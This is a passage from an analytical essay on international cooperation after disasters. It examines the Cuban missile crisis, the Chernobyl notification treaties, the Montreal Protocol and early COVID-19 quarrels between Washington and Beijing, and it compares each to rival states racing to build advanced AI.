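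### Different payoffs for war and for weapons

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the American political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) argues that rules constrained the two superpowers in particular parts of their rivalry, even though no set of rules governed the whole of it. He finds that they learned about nuclear danger to different degrees in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's deterrent forces. The agreements of the 1960s fit this pattern, since they dealt with communication, fallout and the spread of weapons before they dealt with the size of the two arsenals.

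This is because the crisis affected the choice to go to war differently from the choice to build weapons. It made war look worse to both governments, so both gained from anything that helped them avoid starting one by mistake. But the Soviet Union had also learned that the side with the weaker arsenal has to back down. In the terms used for the AI race, both C and W had risen. If both sides had frozen their arsenals at 1962 levels, the Soviet Union would have remained permanently inferior. The crisis therefore did not create an assurance game in missiles, even though both leaders dreaded war.

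Soviet leaders could believe that more missiles would deter an American attack, so fear of war gave them a reason to build. In an AI race, faster development creates the danger of losing control, so a frightened government should be more inclined to slow down. This makes the missile crisis a harder test of the hopeful view than an AI accident would be. That difference disappears if officials decide that only more capable AI can protect them from the rival's systems, because they would then be reasoning as the Soviet planners did.

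The hotline is the easiest result of the crisis for rivals to copy. Like the hotline, the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 does not require either state to slow down. Getting rid of weapons took far longer. Washington and Moscow eliminated missiles including the Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II under a 1987 treaty, 25 years after the crisis, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes. Gorbachev, who signed the treaty, saw the rivalry differently from Khrushchev. According to *Arms Control*, Khrushchev often presented peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism, whereas Gorbachev held that neither superpower could be secure unless the other was too.

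## Chernobyl and the narrow agreements that followed

The Cuban missile crisis ended before anyone used nuclear weapons. Chernobyl killed people and spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, so it is closer to the disaster that Russell's anonymous executive thought would make governments act. Within five months, the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed two new treaties, one on warning other countries after a nuclear accident and the other on helping countries deal with one. Neither treaty restricted how anyone built or ran a reactor.

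### Five months from explosion to treaty

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its emergency power supply, shortly before 1:24 a.m. on April 26, 1986. Officials misinformed even their own leaders. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the first report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, claimed that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 a.m., that staff were cooling the core and that nobody needed to leave the nearby town. Moscow soon realised that this was wrong and evacuated the town on April 27. But *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* shows that the party secretary for energy still told the Politburo the next day that the staff had been following the regulations.

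Moscow told foreign governments nothing about the accident for more than two days. Then instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and that evening the state news agency TASS issued a few sentences about it. According to The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, TASS followed them with a list of nuclear accidents in the United States. Gorbachev later asked his officials why he had first learned of the radioactive cloud from the Swedes. In the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*, the head of the monitoring service replies that he had told the Ukrainian government at once, but the party leader of Belarus, where much of the fallout landed, says he received nothing.

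Moscow cooperated once the accident was no longer secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1986) reported that Moscow told the agency's visiting head on May 9 that it would share information, and that Soviet experts explained the accident to foreign specialists in Vienna in late August. On September 26 the agency's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification and the Convention on Assistance. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed immediately.

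They could move this fast partly because the IAEA already had guidelines on sharing information after an accident, and in May the leaders of seven industrialised countries had asked for more extensive ones. This fits Wilkinson and colleagues' argument that crises speed up existing procedures more often than they create new ones.

### What the two conventions require

The notification treaty covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste sites, and during the transport of nuclear material. It applies if radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The Centre for International Law's text of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires the state involved to immediately tell the IAEA, and any country the release might reach, what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly send them information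 to help protect people, such as the type and quantity of material released, weather forecasts and radiation measurements. Every member must also keep a contact point open day and night.

A reluctant government could avoid these duties. The state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether the release could matter to other states. It has to report the cause only where that helps predict the spread of radiation, so it could arguably withhold a design fault. Members can refuse to have disputes settled by arbitration or the International Court of Justice, as North Korea did when it signed, and there is no penalty for staying silent.

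The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires less of its members. They tell the IAEA what help they could provide, such as experts and equipment. A state that receives a request must answer promptly, but it may refuse.

The notification treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and three consented on the day it opened for signature. It therefore came into force on October 27, 1986, six months after the explosion (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The assistance treaty followed in February 1987.

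Accidents with nuclear weapons were the most important omission. The notification treaty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" but does not list weapons, so accidents with them are among those that states "may" report. Many governments objected. The five recognised nuclear powers responded by promising to report such accidents voluntarily, and China repeated its promise in a formal note that November. The IAEA's list of declarations shows that Egypt interpreted the treaty in light of these promises, but they did not become part of it. Governments thus accepted a duty to report accidents at their power stations, while reporting accidents with the weapons at the centre of their rivalry remained voluntary. An AI agreement with the same exemption would cover accidents involving a company's chatbot but not those in a military laboratory.

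### Why reactor design remained a national matter

In 1989 the organisations that run nuclear power plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members send teams to examine one another's plants, and the teams report in confidence. Confidentiality encourages plant managers to admit problems, but it also prevents governments from using the reports to check on each other.

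The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, was the first treaty to deal with how countries run their reactors. Its members must have a nuclear regulator and report on the safety of their plants at regular meetings, where other members question them. The treaty covers only civil power plants on land, and it has no inspectors or sanctions. Its preamble, reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that each state is responsible for its own installations. American officials concluded that the United States, the largest producer of nuclear power, could comply without new legislation, so the treaty required little that the country was not already doing.

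Governments had a chance to go further after March 2011, when a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Switzerland proposed amending the treaty's article on design and construction so that stricter standards would apply to old reactors as well as new ones. The attempt failed in February 2015 after a year of diplomacy. Hibbs (2015), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that countries with older reactors, especially the United States, feared they would have to shut some of them down.

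The IAEA (2015) reports that the conference's president proposed a declaration instead when he saw that members would not agree on the amendment. The *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* is a political commitment, not a legal one. Under it, states should design new plants to prevent accidents and long-term contamination. They should also regularly review the safety of existing plants and make reasonably practicable improvements, which lets each government decide what it can afford.

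States accepted notification but not design standards largely because notification required much less of them. A state that promises to report accidents has to do almost nothing until one happens, and by then a neighbour's instruments may reveal it anyway. In return, each state gets a warning when something goes wrong elsewhere. A state that doubts its rival's promise still loses little by making its own, so the situation is close to what game theorists call harmony, in which states need little trust to cooperate. A design standard costs money at once, and countries with many old reactors pay most of it. It also requires a government to let others judge whether a plant that supplies its cities is good enough.

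Rivalry between states had little to do with the amendment's failure in 2015. According to a Bloomberg report on Swissinfo, American and Russian diplomats worked together against it, although the war in Ukraine had brought relations to a post-Cold War low. The United States generated the most nuclear power and Russia exported the most reactors, so stricter rules would have cost both countries money. Similarly, even if an AI accident convinced Washington and Beijing that neither would exploit the other's restraint, both could still reject binding limits because their own industries would bear the cost.

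### How the official cause changed

A narrow lesson is a response that fixes the immediate cause of an accident without changing the competition that produced the risk. At Chernobyl the pressure came from demand for electricity rather than a race with another country, but the official accounts still show how a lesson becomes narrow. Officials decide what they have to fix based on what investigators say went wrong.

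At the Vienna meeting in August 1986, the Soviet delegation attributed the disaster to an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators. A group of safety experts advising the IAEA found this plausible and repeated it in its report, INSAG-1. The Soviet account did acknowledge some of the reactor's faults. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* described one of them at the time. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design that uses graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and water to cool the core. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. When it boils into steam, it absorbs fewer, so power can rise, which makes more steam.

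The delegation left out a second fault, in the control rods that operators lower into the core to stop the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the reaction there. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in. At Chernobyl nearly all of them were raised, so the operators' emergency shutdown may have triggered the final surge of power.

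Soviet leaders knew about this fault. On July 3, seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, the head of the government's commission of inquiry told the Politburo that the rods could make the reaction worse when they first entered the core. He called the operators' mistakes the key cause, but reported that experts expected an international inspection to leave the reactor "ostracized". That was a likely motive for not mentioning the rods in Vienna, since many other RBMKs were in use and the country needed their electricity.

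Soviet experts first acknowledged the fault abroad in 1987. After two Soviet inquiries produced more evidence, the IAEA's advisers revised their conclusions in a 1992 report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7). They rejected or qualified several charges against the operators.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Conclusion in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below the minimum permitted power | No such minimum existed at the time |
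| They ran all eight main pumps at once | No document prohibited it, though some flow rates were too high |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved it, and it probably did not affect the accident |
| They disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Normal procedure required this at low power |
| They kept too few control rods in the core | True, but the danger was different from what people had understood |

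The advisers still severely criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned. But they now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to the designers, managers and regulators who had ignored warnings. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about the fault and promised to correct it, but did not fix it. Chernobyl's director told the Politburo he had not known about a similar accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975.

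A fuller explanation also includes the incentives behind the accident. The Politburo heard that the director received double pay for meeting the electricity quota, and that the designers had put economy first. The IAEA advisers concluded that the regulator had been too weak to resist pressure for production. Blaming the night shift did not address any of these problems. The Soviet state was unwilling to tell other countries all it had learned, and its official account blamed people, but its engineers did repair the reactors. They replaced the control rods, cut the time to insert them to 12 seconds and made the reaction less sensitive to steam.

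Nuclear experts in other countries found the Soviet explanation useful too. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, they stressed how different the RBMK was from Western reactors and endorsed the emphasis on human error. Both points placed the fault outside their own plants. Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator and later became WANO's first chairman, put more of the blame on design. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quotes him as saying "the designer failed", but he also pointed out that a British assessment in 1977 had found such reactors unacceptable.

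It was reasonable to say that a Western plant would not explode in the same way, but a mistake to conclude that other countries had nothing to learn, since a weak regulator or a manager under pressure can be dangerous with any type of reactor. Soviet officials had made the same mistake after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The United States improved operator training and the study of minor incidents after that accident, but the IAEA's director general wrote in his foreword to INSAG-7 that the Soviet Union had not acted on those lessons.

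Italy did not dismiss Chernobyl as a Soviet problem. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and their government then closed the country's reactors. But Italy had no rival that would gain from its decision. If a Chinese AI laboratory had an accident, American officials could point to real differences in how the two countries train and test their systems to avoid asking whether competition was making American laboratories careless too.

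### Did Chernobyl push Gorbachev toward arms control?

If Chernobyl helped to end part of the nuclear arms race, that would support the hopeful view much more strongly than a treaty about warnings does. In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Zubok argues in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the accident mattered a great deal. In his account, Gorbachev wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but hesitated because he feared Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile shield. Chernobyl then "forced his hand", and he immediately decided to achieve a breakthrough in arms control.

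In his first public comment on the accident, Gorbachev said it had shown "what an abyss will open" in a nuclear war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. He also extended a Soviet pause in nuclear testing and offered to meet Reagan. But he was under attack for his government's secrecy, and talking about peace was a good way to change the subject. He also accused the Western media of exploiting the accident to justify a military build-up.

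Gorbachev's private remarks are better evidence. In *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*, his foreign policy aide Chernyaev (1986) recorded him saying that one or two more accidents like Chernobyl would be worse than total nuclear war. But he was demanding that ministers take the clean-up seriously, and he went on to complain about 1.8 billion roubles in lost production. In the published excerpts from the long Politburo discussion on July 3, he asks about staff, reactor design and the location of power stations, and nobody draws a conclusion about nuclear weapons.

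The main reasons for the INF Treaty predated the accident. Savranskaya and Blanton begin their account, *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, with Soviet military planners in the 1970s. Warsaw Pact war plans required troops to advance 150 kilometres a day through Europe. Studies showed that they could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. So the planners knew before Chernobyl what fallout would do to their own troops.

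In 1981 Reagan had proposed eliminating both sides' intermediate-range missiles, a plan known as the zero option. By mid-1985 the Soviet General Staff had secretly drafted a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced it in January 1986, three months before Chernobyl. Its first stage included removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy, and he described the American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe as "a gun pressed to our temple".

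The accident also did not remove the last obstacle to an agreement. When Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he would agree to eliminate the missiles only as part of a package that also limited SDI, and the summit failed. He dropped that condition in February 1987, after his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that keeping it would leave too little time to reach a larger agreement with Reagan in office. The approaching end of Reagan's term explains this decision, made ten months after the explosion, better than fear of radiation does.

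Chernobyl therefore does not explain why Gorbachev wanted to get rid of these missiles. It may have made him more determined, and it gave him an argument against opponents at home. Zubok says Gorbachev used it to attack the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power. American officials similarly used the September 11 attacks to pursue a war some of them already wanted, though Gorbachev's aim was disarmament. If he had wanted to win the arms race, he could have used the same disaster to demand better discipline and technology.

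The accident may have had more influence on inspection. In September 1986, at talks in Stockholm on conventional forces, the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its own territory for the first time in an arms control agreement. Zubok says this later proved essential for carrying out the INF Treaty. He also argues that Chernobyl had discredited secrecy, which would have weakened the usual Soviet objection to foreign inspectors. The timing fits, but Gorbachev already wanted agreements that were impossible without inspection, so the change might have come anyway. If Zubok is right, the accident mainly made it easier for two governments to act on a goal they already shared.

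### What notification has achieved

States have reported accidents most readily when they could not hide them. In March 2011, Japan began informing the IAEA about Fukushima on the day of the tsunami, while television stations around the world were showing the damage. But in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106, no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russian officials denied that the plant was the source.

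The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health. Even if the plant had leaked, Russia could have argued that the treaty did not apply, because the release did not matter for another country's safety. Two cases do not show how often states comply, and nobody can count the accidents that governments have successfully concealed. But these cases suggest that detection by foreign instruments is a large part of what keeps states honest about accidents.

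Advocates of small first steps can point to how many countries have joined. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations, and according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, Kyrgyzstan joined as recently as 2025. The narrow agreements were also a foundation, in the sense that the 1994 treaty on nuclear safety refers to both 1986 conventions in its preamble and goes further by requiring members to explain how they run their plants before anything goes wrong.

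Countries were slow to build on these agreements, and they did not adopt rules that would force a country to close an unsafe reactor. Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, gave mixed assessments of the Vienna Declaration. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn’t achieved". In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement from his agency, ENSI, he called the result a success. Both views are defensible, because almost every country with nuclear power had endorsed the Swiss principles but none had a new legal duty to follow them.

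The first agreements after Chernobyl probably did not prevent stronger ones, since the countries that blocked the Swiss amendment objected to its cost and did not claim that the existing treaties were enough. But nearly three decades of meetings and reports had not persuaded them to accept that cost. Rival states could agree just as quickly to report AI accidents, though they would find it harder to catch a government that stayed silent, because a system that escapes its operators inside a closed laboratory leaves no radioactive cloud for neighbouring countries to detect.

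## What the ozone hole contributed to the ozone treaty

After Chernobyl, governments agreed to report nuclear accidents but kept control of how they built reactors. They went much further to protect the ozone layer, a region high in the atmosphere where ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of a profitable family of industrial chemicals, and in 1990 to give it up altogether. Governments signed the 1987 treaty before scientists had settled what caused the massive hole they had discovered in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Popular accounts still credit the shock of that discovery. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, "the world was struck with fear" and leaders then coordinated action. If shock were the whole explanation, the treaty would be the best precedent for expecting an AI accident to produce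 mutual restraint.

### The order of events

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used to cool refrigerators and propel the contents of spray cans. They were stable and nontoxic, so for decades nobody suspected they were harmful. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made CFCs a threat to the ozone layer. Because CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, they drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation eventually splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a chain reaction.

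| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation that sets no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | Joseph Farman and two British colleagues report the Antarctic hole |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires a 50 per cent cut by 1998 |
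| Autumn 1987 to March 1988 | Scientists establish that chlorine compounds cause the hole |
| 1988 | DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, decides to stop making them |
| 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to end production and use by 2000 |

Farman's team found that springtime ozone above its Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Satellites had missed the loss because their software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

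Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that during the talks most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the theory of ozone loss and might have had a natural cause. He added that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the latitudes where most people live. Benedick therefore calls the treaty preventive action rather than a response to harmful events.

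While the negotiators were finishing their work in Montreal, scientists were flying instruments through the ozone hole. About two weeks after the signing, they announced their first results, which showed a great deal of chlorine and the worst seasonal drop in Antarctic ozone up to then. In March 1988 an international panel blamed the hole on CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals. It also reported small but significant ozone losses over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

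In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein lists the panel's 1988 report among the findings that helped lead to the Montreal Protocol, although the report appeared six months after the signing. This error places the strongest evidence about the hole before the decision, which makes the shock look more important to the original treaty than it was.

### Why large cuts paid for the United States

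The United States had begun to restrict CFCs long before anyone reported a hole. People could easily picture skin cancer and didn't need spray cans, so after the first warnings American consumers cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half. A 1978 ban on CFC aerosols then reduced their production by nearly 95 per cent. When the United States began to press for international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to copy this ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing extra.

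The Montreal Protocol covered many more uses, but Sunstein argues that it was still an extraordinary bargain for the United States. He uses Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | All parties comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to the United States** | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| **Cost to the United States** | – | 21 | 21 |
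| **Net benefit** | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| **Ozone lost by 2050** | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| **Ozone lost by 2100** | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these figures, the United States would gain about 65 dollars for every dollar it spent, even if no other country acted. This was closer to a harmony game than to an assurance game, so the United States did not have to trust the Soviet Union, Britain or China before making its own cuts.

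The table does not show how the United States would have fared if every other country had cut CFCs and it had not, a comparison needed to establish harmony. But the US cuts cost only 21 billion dollars, so the country would have gained by not cutting while others did only if its cuts contributed less than 0.6 per cent of the total benefit. That is very unlikely, since it accounted for almost half of world CFC use in the mid-1970s.

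The last row shows why the United States still wanted a treaty. Acting alone would delay the damage, but by 2100 growing use in other countries would have destroyed nearly as much ozone as if nobody had acted. The net benefit was more than two and a half times as large if every country took part as it was if the United States acted alone.

The benefit estimates depend on forecasts that ran to 2165 and included more than five million American deaths from skin cancer. The EPA also gave considerable weight to people not yet born, and may have wanted the treaty to look good. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 reprint of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of acting alone by a factor of fifty, the true benefit would still have exceeded the cost.

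Officials' beliefs also matter more here than whether those beliefs were right. The White House budget office was sceptical of strong controls, and some opponents in the administration claimed that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. A separate study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the benefit of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, even using industry's own cost estimate. Sunstein writes that this study helped settle the dispute.

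Officials could have concluded that large cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals were worthwhile without considering the ozone hole. The forecasts behind the treaty came from models of gradual ozone loss, which, as Benedick points out, had failed to predict the hole over Antarctica.

### How the treaty made it costly to stay out

Other governments saw less to gain. The European Community, led by France, Italy and Britain, preferred to wait for more evidence, and its CFC producers wanted to avoid the cost of switching to other chemicals. During the negotiations, Benedick's delegation came across an official European instruction written on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" that needed a rich man's solution. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than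 90 per cent of its CFCs.

A treaty that only some countries joined could also have failed because factories could have moved to non-member countries and exported from there, a problem economists call leakage. The treaty therefore banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the ban gave countries a strong incentive to join, and that the threat to restrict trade was credible because carrying it out would protect members' own cuts.

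Barrett modelled the incentive in a 2016 paper, and a set of lecture slides, Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), gives the payoffs. Without the ban, each country's cut costs it more than the benefit it gets from that cut, so it would rather leave the work to others, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With the ban, a member loses trade with every country outside the treaty, and an outsider loses trade with every member. If each lost trading partner costs a country the same amount, it follows that joining is the better choice when

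(other countries inside − other countries outside) × cost of losing one trading partner > net cost of cutting CFCs

Suppose there are ten other countries, losing trade with one of them costs 1, and cutting CFCs costs 2 after subtracting the country's own benefit. If five of the ten have joined, the country loses five trading partners whether or not it joins, so it stays out and saves the 2. If seven have joined, staying out loses it those seven partners, while joining loses it only the other three. Joining therefore saves 4 in trade, which is more than the cost of cutting CFCs, so it joins. The tipping point is six members, where the two choices are equally good.

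The ban thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with many players. Everyone joining is an equilibrium, but so is nobody joining, because the first country to join would cut itself off from all the rest. Some country has to join first, and the United States had reason to do so without the ban. The ban must also threaten enough trade. If losing a partner reduced a country's payoff by only 0.1 in the example, even an outsider facing ten members would lose just 1 from the ban and save 2 by not joining. As Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains, the market left for non-members shrank with each country that joined, until the rest were all but forced to follow.

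Barrett reports that the members never had to impose the ban, and concludes that the threat was enough. The record fits his explanation, but countries may also have joined because the other terms were attractive. Developing countries could increase their use of CFCs for ten years before they had to cut it. In 1990 the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries help cover poorer countries' costs of complying. Pledges to the fund for 1991 to 2005 came to $2.1 billion, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2010). Members offered this money while the threat of the ban was still in place, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

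The fund mattered because poorer countries would not have benefited overall from acting alone. Ozone loss raises the risk of skin cancer mainly for people with light skin, and poorer countries' industries were only beginning to use CFCs. The game-theoretic study *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that these countries could have used their bargaining position to demand more, and that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable. The agreement nevertheless held, and almost every country eventually joined.

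### Did substitutes come before the treaty or after it?

A government finds it easier to ban a product when its own companies can sell the replacement. The American aerosol ban gave DuPont and its competitors an early reason to look for other chemicals. In 1986, after progress on substitutes, DuPont endorsed an international freeze. That September, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls. European officials suspected that American companies had already developed substitutes in secret. Once DuPont expected to sell new chemicals, it also had reason to want as many countries as possible in the treaty, since competitors elsewhere could have kept selling the cheaper old ones.

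Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that advances on alternatives to CFCs began long before the Montreal treaty and made political action easier. Benedick emphasises the treaty's effect on later technology. He says it set targets that the best technology available in 1987 could not meet, but made research into replacements profitable by guaranteeing that the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the treaty, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a substance derived from citrus fruit.

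The two accounts are compatible, because CFCs were much easier to replace in some uses than in others. Companies already had substitutes for the CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, so a first ban cost little. In 1987 they still lacked good replacements for some other uses, but they had made enough progress to believe they could find them. Falkner (2005) goes further and treats international companies as part of the solution as well as part of the problem. The history of the British producer Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) supports his view. ICI had encouraged the British government to resist controls, but by the time of the London meeting it had seen the commercial opportunity in substitutes, and Britain had changed sides.

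### What the hole changed

Sunstein thinks the hole mattered even before Montreal. He quotes Maxwell and Weiner, who wrote in a study of British policy that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics" of the negotiations. A hole the size of the United States is much easier to imagine than a forecast for 2050, and people can fear something that scientists have not yet explained. Benedick also has a reason to present the treaty as a triumph of foresight, because he was a diplomat who persuaded governments to act on incomplete evidence.

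Between 1985 and 1987, European governments went from relying on voluntary codes to offering a freeze, and finally accepted a 50 per cent cut, a compromise with the 95 per cent that the Americans wanted. The hole may have been one reason. But in the same two years, an international assessment concluded that growing use of CFCs would cause large losses of ozone, companies made progress on substitutes, and Washington adopted an extreme position and held it for months. We cannot tell from the dates how much the hole contributed.

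Britain's conduct suggests that the hole alone did not persuade the main opponents of controls. British scientists had discovered the hole, but in 1985 their government, which still opposed serious controls, stopped funding their Antarctic mission. Benedick says the government's motives were obviously political. The American chemical industry's trade association paid for the work instead, because its members wanted the results whatever they showed.

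The discovery of the ozone hole only partly broke industry's resistance to controls. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), that resistance "collapsed in just two years" after the discovery. American companies did accept controls within 16 months, and DuPont linked its support for a freeze to caution after the discovery. But their European competitors, who had the same evidence and had made less progress on substitutes, were still resisting in 1987.

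The hole had a much clearer effect after Montreal, once scientists had explained it. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, and then the springtime collapses began. By 1988 chlorine had reached 3 parts per billion and was still rising. Even if it stayed at that level, the hole would be permanent, so chlorine had to fall back to 2 or below for the hole to close. A 50 per cent cut in CFCs could not achieve this, because they stay in the atmosphere for decades and the remaining emissions would keep adding to the total.

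The explanation of the hole therefore gave governments a reason to end production completely and a number to aim for. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cooperated far better when they knew where the danger began, and these governments now had a good estimate. DuPont decided to leave the CFC business after the same findings, and the European Community, which had resisted a 50 per cent cut three years earlier, pressed for a clear timetable to end CFCs. Good substitutes were also closer by then, so industry again made it easier to act on the new evidence.

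Governments could act quickly because the Montreal Protocol already required them to review its limits regularly with advice from panels of experts. When the alarm made stronger limits politically possible, they had already signed the treaty they needed to strengthen, although it did not take effect until January 1989. If the 1987 negotiations had failed, the 1988 findings might still have led to a treaty, but negotiators would have had to settle the trade ban and the treatment of poorer countries before they could discuss a complete phase-out.

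The ozone hole probably made the first agreement more urgent and certainly helped tighten it. But it was not the reason that the United States stood to gain from acting alone, that poorer countries received money to comply, or that staying outside the treaty was costly.

### How the structure compares with AI

Countries could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators because a substitute did the same job. States that race to build the most capable AI want the capability itself, and no developer has shown how to provide it without the risk of losing control. Narrower systems could replace advanced AI for some purposes, much as other propellants replaced CFCs in spray cans. A safe design that performed as well as a dangerous one would change the politics much more, because the company that owned it would have the same motive DuPont had to support restrictions on its competitors.

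Going without CFCs was also cheap, and the EPA put the American cost at 21 billion dollars whether or not other countries joined. A country that stopped alone could lose sales to competitors, but it did not become weaker than its enemies. How much a country would lose by stopping AI development depends on its rival. If the winner's advantage is small, stopping may be no worse than giving up CFCs, but a government that expects the winner to dominate the world would regard stopping alone as a surrender. A frightening accident would not reduce that loss as a cheap substitute reduced the loss from giving up CFCs.

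Compliance with the ozone treaty was fairly easy to check. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, customs officers could check whether a refrigerator contained them, and scientists could measure them in the air, which in recent years has exposed apparent violations. Large AI data centres are visible too, but an inspector outside one cannot tell whether its owner is training a forbidden model or running permitted ones. Negotiators of the ozone treaty faced a similar difficulty when they considered a further ban on trade in goods, such as electronics, that were made using CFCs but no longer contained any. Barrett says that experts judged this ban impracticable and the members never adopted it. An AI agreement that regulated how developers train their models would have to solve the same problem, because a finished model may show little sign of whether its developer took the required precautions.

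## COVID-19 and the problem of blame

Nobody could tell which country's CFCs had destroyed the ozone over Antarctica, because gases from every country mix in the air. COVID-19, by contrast, first appeared in Wuhan, China, and went on to kill more than a million people in the United States, China's rival. It also shut down much of the Chinese economy, so both governments stood to gain by sharing what they knew about the virus and how the outbreak began. Even so, relations between them deteriorated sharply in 2020.

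### The quarrels of 2020

The dispute over blame prevented an agreement between the United States and its allies before it prevented one with China. On March 25, 2020, the foreign ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met by video. The US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, wanted them to call the disease the "Wuhan virus", although the World Health Organization (WHO) had cautioned against naming it after a place. BuzzFeed News saw an American draft that used the name throughout. The ministers agreed on priorities but issued no joint statement. American officials insisted that they had never planned one, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. The G7's finance ministers had issued a joint statement the day before, in which they called the disease COVID-19.

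Chinese officials were making accusations of their own. On March 12 Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, wrote on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan, where American military athletes had competed in October 2019. He had no evidence, and he then shared an article from a conspiracy website. Washington summoned the Chinese ambassador, who later disowned the theory in public. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Virality Project (China): Coronavirus Conspiracy Claims*, a Stanford study from the end of March, found that Chinese officials had stopped promoting it. But other officials and state media returned to the claim repeatedly, as late as December 2020, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese officials claim that COVID-19 originated in US biological defense laboratory*.

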